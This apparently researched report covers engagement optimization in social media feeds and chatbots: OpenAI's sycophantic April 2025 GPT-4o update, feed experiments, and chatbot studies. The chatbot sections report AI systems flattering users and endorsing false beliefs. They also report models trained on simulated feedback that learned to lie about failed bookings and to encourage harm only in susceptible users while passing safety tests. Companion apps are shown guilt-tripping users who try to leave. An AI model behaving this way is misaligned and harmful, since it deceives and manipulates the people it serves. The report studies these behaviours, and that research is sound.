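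OpenAI describes this warning slightly differently in its post-mortem, saying that its in-house testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Either way, OpenAI relied on its good test results over the testers' concerns.

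OpenAI did not require a sycophancy test before launch, although it had already told its models to avoid sycophancy and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI began releasing HH on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

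On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, GG, a process that took about a day. GG had come out in late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding than older models. The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the same problem.

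OpenAI traced the flattery to several changes that had each looked good separately, including the new reward for thumbs-up clicks and better use of memory. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training adds a reply's score for quality to its score for users' approval, multiplied by a weight:

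| Reply to the café idea | Quality | Approval | Total at weight 0.3 | Total at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 1.04 |

The honest reply wins as long as the weight is below 0.5. If two changes each raise the weight from zero to 0.3, both pass when engineers test them separately. Together they raise the weight to 0.6, and the flattering reply wins.

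The public records of the April update support the charge that OpenAI released a version its own staff had doubts about because users liked it and came back more often. That could have happened without anyone at OpenAI wanting flattery. Eight American states made a broader charge than these records support in lawsuits filed in October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and build dependence. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update is some evidence against the idea that it planned the flattery, though public complaints gave the company little choice.

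### Two kinds of emergency

That spring, OpenAI declared an internal "code orange" over sycophancy and assigned more people to it. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less flattering model. Many users found it cold, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that the effort to reduce sycophancy also reduced engagement, and that OpenAI spent much of the second half of 2025 trying to regain it without restoring the flattery. If so, OpenAI accepted a commercial cost to make its chatbot safer, as Meta did with private accounts for teenagers.

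In October, the company declared another "code orange", this time about growth. Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to the memo with the 5% target for daily active users. Nothing public shows whether anyone's pay depended on the target. The memo's other goals are not public, so they may have included guardrails.

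Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" in early December, calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and postponing other projects, including advertising. According to the Journal article that Low reposted, Altman asked in his memo for "better use of user signals" and said ChatGPT should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. Training on user signals had made GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst side effects and could now get the benefits. A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review and safety systems so that ChatGPT can be warm without being too agreeable.

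The belief that the side effects were under control had some basis. OpenAI had changed its training to keep user feedback from becoming too strong a signal, and it had promised to test for sycophancy before each release. But the October target and the December memo pushed its staff to make more use of users' approval, and any delay risked losing ground to competitors. A new side effect is easy to miss under those conditions.

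The growth campaign missed at least one goal, which was for ChatGPT to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which by the company's own count only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used every day (Fortune, 2026). That small share is weak evidence of how many people would have preferred the warmer model, because OpenAI had made a different model the default.

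### What OpenAI says it optimizes

OpenAI's public statements since the rollback mostly concern time and usefulness. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company introduced break reminders for long sessions and promised to improve how it measures long-term usefulness, instead of relying on whether people liked an answer in the moment. Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong later described the aim as "healthy engagement".

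OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) covers the company's published rules for how its models should behave. These include a commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". According to the post, the rules describe behavior the company is working toward, and its models don't yet follow them fully.

The April update offers a good test of these statements. A ban on optimizing for time spent would not have stopped HH, since the reports mention daily return and user preference, not longer sessions. A ban on "non-beneficial" time might not have stopped it either, because OpenAI decides what is beneficial and the users in the test seemed to like the model. OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, and by that measure HH was the most useful version in the test.

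That reasoning is weakest when people come to a chatbot for reassurance. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let testers' doubts block a launch, the change that would have made the most difference. Outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps that promise, because they would have to know about models the company decided not to release.

### Microsoft's plan to "make people addicted"

In June 2026, Microsoft announced Scout, an assistant that carries out tasks in its office software. The same day, 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* quoted from an internal plan for the product, which employees had been testing since March under the name ClawPilot. The first of the plan's three phases was "Make people addicted", and together the phases were to lead "from addictive app to agentic platform".

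404 Media's follow-up, *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI*, gives more of the plan's text. In the first phase, Microsoft would keep releasing the pilot app, attract more users, and build up skills and tools that make people "depend on it daily". According to the plan, this was already happening organically.

Two days after the first article, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that addiction was "absolutely a non goal" and that the company was doing the exact opposite. He claimed not to know what the document was or who was "writing and leaking this nonsense", and said those responsible might want to work elsewhere. A company spokesperson said Scout was meant to save people time, not to encourage dependency or increase screen time.

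404 Media points out that the document named its authors as Omar Shahine, the vice president in charge of Scout, and Jakob Werner, another executive. It also carried a note that they had "co-created" it with AI and that a human had verified every sentence. An AI model may therefore have supplied the word "addicted", but the people running the product apparently read it and left it in.

People in the software business often call a product addictive when they only mean that users love it, and daily dependence on a tool that sorts email isn't necessarily harmful. The published excerpts don't describe the self-control problem that economists count as part of addiction. Lock-in is a more realistic concern with an assistant like Scout, because dozens of automated tasks would be hard to move to a rival, as would a chatbot's stored memory. The message from Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, shows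 that he did not want to be associated with the goal, but not whether the company changed the plan.

### Where engagement entered each product

The table sorts the cases by the three ways a metric can influence a product. "Not known" means there is no public evidence either way.

| Case | Trained on engagement | Selected by engagement | Given as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai, 2023 | Yes, through a reward model that filters replies | Tested for retention | Yes, the stated aim of the research |
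| Meta's CharacterFlywheel, 2024–25 | Partly, through p(continue) | Yes, tested for breadth and depth | Yes, the team's stated goal |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | On approval, not on return visits | Partly, according to four employees | Return was a yardstick, but no target is public |
| OpenAI's "code orange", October 2025 | Not known | Not known | Yes, 5% more daily active users |
| Microsoft's Scout, 2026 | Not known | Not known | Yes, in a plan that the chief executive rejected |

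Meta is the clearest case because it published the evidence itself. Its case also shows that engagement can influence training in small ways. Training relied mostly on annotators' opinions, and p(continue) only helped to choose examples. But the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they seemed, and Meta kept the methods that did well in A/B tests. For instance, breadth rose by 1.5% when Meta switched to a different reinforcement learning method. Over many rounds, such selection shapes the training process as well as the finished product.

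OpenAI's April update is harder to classify. OpenAI trained the model on approval, not return visits, but the employees' accounts suggest that the two rose together in GPT-4o. If so, the distinction is less reassuring. It is also unclear how much the higher return rate contributed to the decision to release HH, because users preferred its replies as well. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the return rates for HH and the versions it beat, and the launch criterion it used that week.

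## Experiments on social media feeds

Companies rarely publish how changes to a feed affect its users, so academic researchers have run their own experiments. They have paid people to leave a platform, changed which posts appear first, and hidden toxic posts. Most of the effects are small, and researchers usually express them in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. Someone in the middle of a group of 100 who improved by 0.1 standard deviations would overtake about four others.

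### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time offline, including with friends and family, and reported feeling better than those who stayed on Facebook. Their political views became less polarized, but they knew less about the news. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended, which is consistent with use being partly a habit.

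Before the 2020 presidential election, two of the same economists helped lead a study about 20 times as large. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups therefore knew they were in a study about leaving social media, which makes it less likely that one group gave the answers it thought the researchers wanted.

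After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. A combined index of their answers improved by 0.060 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain because it missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested.

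People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other smartphone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps, so the Instagram result compares Instagram with those apps, not with time offline. Like Meta's own pilot study, the experiment can't separate the effect of an app from the effect of tuning it to engagement, which would require changing the feed.

### Switching the algorithm off

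The simplest change to a feed is to show posts in chronological order. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this on consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 campaign in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* The study came from the same collaboration between academics and Meta as the large deactivation experiment. People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers found no significant change in polarization.

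Other experiments in the collaboration removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third, and neither change had a detectable effect on political attitudes over a few weeks or months. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* concludes that the algorithm may not be to blame for Americans' polarization. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook’s and Instagram’s* emphasizes the algorithm's effect on what people saw. Facebook's normal feed showed them more uncivil language and fewer posts from sources on the other side than the version with fewer like-minded sources did.

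One possible reason is that the participants had already used the algorithm for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by switching the algorithm on for some users as well as off for others. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

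When these people switched to the algorithm, their engagement, as measured by survey questions about their use of X, rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. When people who had been using the algorithm switched it off, their engagement fell by only 0.06, which could be due to chance, and their views stayed the same. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. A study that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being or on hostility between supporters of the two parties.

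A more drastic experiment suggests that a company could lose a lot of usage by abandoning ranking. Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok on an experiment with 8 million users, some of whom received randomly chosen posts instead of ranked ones. These users' exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but they used the app 35% less. They also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, so the algorithm was not the only reason such posts spread.

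Random and chronological feeds remove useful sorting along with the harmful kind. A random feed might bury a cooking video someone would have loved, and a chronological one gives more space to whoever posts most often. Use therefore probably fell more in these experiments than it would after a more careful change.

### What users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Americans. In February 2023, software in their browsers recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both sets in mixed order.

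Compared with the latest tweets, the tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They made readers angrier, but also slightly happier. When the researchers asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. A company that looked only at time spent would not have seen that users liked its political selection less.

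The researchers then built a hypothetical feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because people had rejected tweets from the other party and tweets attacking their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make their feeds more one-sided.

Participants could only answer "yes", "no" or "indifferent", so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, attacks on opponents became much rarer and the feed did not become more one-sided. Nobody used either feed, so the study can't show whether people would have come back as often. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement.

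### Moving hostile posts down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that changed people's real feeds on X. A browser extension sent posts to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

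In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans used the extension for ten days, with their feeds unchanged for the first three. The researchers then moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more for another, each with its own control group. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. People who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the difference had disappeared in a survey after the experiment.

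Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of the usual rise in hostility between the parties. That comparison makes a change of two points out of 100 sound larger, and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to four points. Time on X, daily sessions, likes and reposts did not change significantly. The estimates tended toward slightly lower engagement when people saw less hostility, and the study was too small to rule out a modest loss.

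*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger and longer test that compared five alternative algorithms with the normal feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit. It followed 9,386 Americans for about six months around the 2024 election. Two of the algorithms moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or careful reasoning, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. The other three added posts from a prepared collection.

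The table shows how each algorithm changed an index of hostility between the parties, an index of users' experiences, and time on each platform. Changes in the two indices are in standard deviations. Results in bold are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Algorithm | Hostility | Experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−7%** | **+16%** | **−12%** |
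| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −6% | +5% | −11% |
| Political posts replaced by ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−8%** | **+12%** | −8% |
| News added from reliable outlets | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−7%** | +6% | −2% |
| Political posts replaced by ones both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +1% | **−17%** | +1% |

Together, the algorithms lowered hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants rated their own party about 40 points higher than the other on a 100-point scale, and the gap shrank by 1.5 points, although that change alone could be due to chance. The experiment found no effect on well-being, and its measurements were precise enough to make an average gain of more than about 0.03 standard deviations unlikely. People gained more than that by leaving Facebook in 2020. The questions differed between the two studies, though, and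 the new algorithms worked only in desktop browsers, so people kept their normal feeds on their phones.

Users' experiences became slightly worse on average. The index combined users' answers about whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. The decline came mainly from the algorithm that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. Both showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow, and some of the news was presumably upsetting. The most promising result came from moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down, which reduced hostility without clearly making users' experiences worse.

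Four of the five algorithms increased time on X, although only two of the increases are statistically clear. If X had already been showing people the posts that kept them there longest, no outside algorithm could have increased that time. X may therefore have been able to reduce hostility while increasing use. The same four algorithms lowered use on Facebook.

The results for single algorithms are safer to use than the paper's headline figures for time, which are supposed to cover all five algorithms but are the same as those for the first two alone. Many people also dropped out. About 17,000 installed the extension, 9,386 met the requirements for the analysis, and 3,739 people answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people with altered feeds dropped out more often, which makes a serious bias less likely.

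### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through ads on Twitter, and gave them the extension. After two weeks of observation, it hid toxic text from about half of them for six weeks, without notice. The extension hid any text that software predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, about 7% of what the platforms would otherwise have shown.

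Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or 7%. Time on Twitter did not change significantly, but people opened it 1.4 fewer times a day, a drop of about a quarter. The toxicity of their own posts also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If a platform hid toxic posts for everyone, people would therefore write fewer of them.

These results show that toxic posts keep people on a platform, but they don't show that the posts make people better off. In the final survey, the researchers found no effect on well-being or on how much people valued the extension. Only about half the participants answered, so the survey could easily have missed a small effect.

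The researchers showed posts to another 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for doing so. The researchers then asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts again. They found weak evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one. Swearing made no clear difference to the amount, and people found posts with swearing more entertaining.

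This fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people stay on impulse in a feed they don't much value. But the model fits only the hateful posts, and a filter that hides every rude word will also remove some things people enjoy.

### How much use a company would give up

Of the six more selective changes that researchers tested on Facebook, five lowered time spent by 6% to 9%, and one raised it by 1%. On X, the selective changes had no consistent effect. Use of Reddit fell by up to 12%, and use of YouTube fell by 7% in the one experiment that included it. Use fell by as much as 35% only in the Indian experiment, which removed ranking altogether. A reasonable estimate is that a company like Facebook would lose 5% to 10% of use, with a good chance that a carefully chosen change would reduce use by less. Use of X might not fall at all.

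A loss of 5% to 10% is large by the standards of companies that run A/B tests. Project Daisy was controversial inside Meta even though it reduced time on Instagram by only about 0.3%.

The drop in time spent may also understate the effect on revenue. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, Facebook users saw 27% fewer ads, three times the percentage drop in time spent. People scrolled through fewer posts in the main feed, where Facebook places its ads. At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand ads, the 2.3 ads a day each person no longer saw were worth about $5.60 a year. Facebook could recover some of this if advertisers paid more to appear next to more pleasant posts, but there is little evidence that they would.

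Much of the lost time went to competitors. Participants whose feeds hid toxic posts spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social media and messaging sites, close to the total they gave up on the three platforms. If all platforms hid toxic posts at once, each would probably lose less time because people would have fewer toxic feeds to switch to, but no experiment has tested this.

The estimate has other weaknesses. Most of the experiments covered only desktop browsers, while people do much of their scrolling on phones. The outside researchers also had to work with posts the platform had already selected, or add new ones from a limited collection. A company could choose from everything on its platform and adjust the new ranking over many rounds, so it could probably find changes that reduce engagement less. The studies also mostly report minutes spent, while companies care a great deal about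 how many people return each day as well.

### The dispute over how large the harm is

The title of Marginal Revolution's blog post on the large deactivation study, *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), sums up the disagreement over how large the effects were. Allcott and colleagues compare them with two other changes in emotional state. Six weeks without Facebook helped about a fifth as much as the average psychological treatment in one review, which improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. The effect of leaving Instagram was about a ninth the size of the decline among young Americans between 2008 and 2022, which was 0.37 standard deviations on a somewhat different index.

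The best evidence that the harm is small comes from these experiments, which were large and randomized but found little effect. Many of the more alarming claims rest on correlations between social media use and poor mental health. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions. Experiments that changed the feed have not found an effect on general well-being either.

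But a small average can hide serious harm to a minority. The average gain of 0.06 standard deviations from leaving Facebook could mean that 6% of people improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. The gain from leaving Instagram appeared to come mostly from women under 25, and the gain from leaving Facebook mostly from people over 35, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons, so they need confirmation. Questions about mood can also miss harmful events, such as the unwanted sexual advances that teenagers reported in Instagram's own survey.

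The experiments may also have been too short and too focused on individuals. Participants in the main group stayed away only five weeks longer than the others, which is too short to show much about the effect of growing up with an app. Each participant also left while their friends stayed. If the app is a collective trap, they would have gained more if their friends had left too.

Both problems matter especially for teenagers, but the American experiments studied adults. The closest group is the women aged 18 to 24 in the Instagram study. Their result is concerning, but it can't replace a study of 14-year-olds, who may be more sensitive to comparison with their friends and have less choice about which apps their classmates use.

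Some of the best evidence of harm to young people comes from Facebook's earliest years. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, cited by Allcott and colleagues, studied Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005 and found that Facebook worsened students' mental health. Because many students at a college joined around the same time, the result includes effects on the whole group, which experiments with scattered individuals miss. But Facebook had no news feed then, so ranking posts by engagement could not have caused the harm. If seeing classmates' profiles was enough to make students feel worse, a better ranking formula would solve only part of the problem.

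## Experiments on chatbots

For tuning a chatbot to engagement to harm people, training on users' approval has to produce a chatbot that flatters or manipulates, its replies have to keep people talking or bring them back, and those people have to end up worse off. Researchers have tested each of these steps, but mostly one at a time and rarely in commercial products.

### Training on simulated approval

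Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on users' approval to see what they would learn. Doing this with real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so a second language model played the users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and repeated a cycle:

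1. The chatbot answers thousands of users, each with an invented problem.
2. The model playing the users judges how each person would rate the answer.
3. Training makes answers like the best-rated ones more likely and answers like the worst-rated ones less likely.
4. The retrained chatbot answers a new batch of users.

The conversations were of four kinds:

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
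|---|---|---|
| Someone confides a wish to do something harmful | Support for the wish | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Someone wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success or talk the person out of the trip |
| Someone is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
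| Someone asks about politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had mostly behaved well.

In this first version, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. Many people who confide in a chatbot would presumably prefer honest advice, so the researchers also tried a version of those conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot saw a short description of each user, which portrayed the susceptible 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent.

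Sound advice pleases 980 out of 1,000 such users, and encouragement of harmful behavior pleases the other 20. The chatbot can please all 1,000 only by telling the two groups apart, so training rewards it for using any clue that helps. It learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and kept giving everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the descriptions no longer called anyone gullible, presumably by picking up on other differences.

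A company could easily miss this harm, because the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking, but as a side effect it began to question whether the trip was a good idea.

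Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble and instructed the simulated users to reward bad answers. They concede that one of the four set-ups is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training on misleading approval can do, but it does not measure how much of real users' approval is misleading. The models were also much smaller than commercial chatbots, though larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family learned similar behavior. The researchers cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince real people that wrong answers were right.

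### How a slight preference grows

Training can increase flattery even if real users reward it less strongly than the simulated users did. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training that uses a reward model. The paper defines sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief revealed in the user's message.

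In the standard method, training raises the reward model's score but charges a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The number β sets the size of the penalty. If the chatbot can only give a flattering or an honest reply, with scores r_F and r_H, the best possible outcome of training is:

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^((r_F − r_H)/β)

Suppose 55% of people prefer the flattering reply, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2 between the two replies' scores. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 7.4. A model that flattered in 20% of its replies would then flatter in 65% of them, even though people were almost evenly split. With β at 0.5, the rate would rise only to 27%, but every improvement training was meant to bring would also be weaker.

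The nearest equivalent in a real product is OpenAI's April 2025 update, which came after OpenAI added a reward for thumbs-up clicks. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples of the updated model's flattery, including praise for a user who said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. This resembles the encouragement in the simulated conversations. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and no public evidence shows that the model singled out susceptible users.

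Real ratings can also mislead. Nie and colleagues found that the share of positive ratings differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures. A model trained to predict ratings could therefore do well by recognizing the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the reply.

### Replies that make it harder to leave

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot, which gives it a chance to respond before they leave that a feed doesn't have. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations with three chatbots, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

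The researchers then tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each app, saying goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers read the replies and classed 59% of them as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average of these five apps. It excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which produced no manipulative replies.

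About a third of the manipulative replies implied the user was leaving too soon. Another fifth suggested the chatbot would suffer, and 13% described holding the user back, sometimes physically.

The audit shows how real products behave but not why. On several of these apps, users create the characters, and some may have written clingy ones. Training on engagement can't be the whole explanation, because Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though its researchers had reported training on engagement in 2023.

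To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes. The program then told them to say goodbye, and the companion gave one of six replies. People could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the averages.

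| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

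All five manipulative replies increased use. The reply that promised one more thing raised the time people stayed by 1.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 to 0.60 for the other four. The paper's claim that engagement rises up to 14-fold fits the number of messages, which is close to zero after a neutral goodbye, but the time people stayed rose about sixfold.

When the companion promised one more thing, people stayed because they were curious. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five replies, but not the extra time, probably because people wrote a quick objection and left. The researchers found no sign that guilt or enjoyment made anyone stay. They read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three quarters of them people had said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, even to a companion that had just grabbed their arm. In a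 further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, and again didn't make people enjoy the conversation more.

The participants left because a program told them to, so they may have been easier to delay than people with their own reasons to leave. The study also ended with the conversation, so it can't show whether anyone would have come back the next day. Participants' intentions to quit suggest that a company would lose customers by begging or threatening them, but not by promising one more thing. A company that kept whichever version did best in A/B tests could therefore end up using that promise without anyone having planned to manipulate people.

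Meta's A/B tests show that tuning a real chatbot can increase its use, but they don't isolate the effect of replies like these. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that real conversations went on more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, but this correlation doesn't show that the messages caused the difference.

### Whether people prefer advice that serves them badly

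Flattery could keep people coming back without any trick at the end of a conversation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery was in 11 models available in 2025, including GPT-4o. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong.

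The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Afterwards, those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

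Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The effects on their judgment were similar but larger. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't weaken its influence.

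The size of these effects depends on the comparison. According to the preprint version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The experiment therefore compares flattery with condemnation, and some of the difference may come from people disliking a chatbot that scolds them. The researchers had considered a neutral version, but readers often took neutral replies as approval.

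*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal dilemmas four times a week with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest didn't use a chatbot for the study. For the neutral chatbot, a second model removed any affirming language from the replies. People with the flattering chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7.

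They spent as much time with other people as before, and their mood was no worse. The likely explanation is that they changed what they compared people with. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. Among users of the flattering chatbot, this gap was 0.13 points. The researchers chose dilemmas that all involved questionable plans, such as neglecting sleep, to study cases where flattery could do damage. The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary mix of conversations.

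In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. A company that trains on such choices would therefore be rewarding chatbots for making people feel understood. But the test offered only three short conversations and one choice, so it is weak evidence of which chatbot people would still be using a month later.

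### How the appeal changes over a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how strongly their replies encouraged friendship with the user, for instance through jokes, simulated emotions or claims to have had experiences of their own. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

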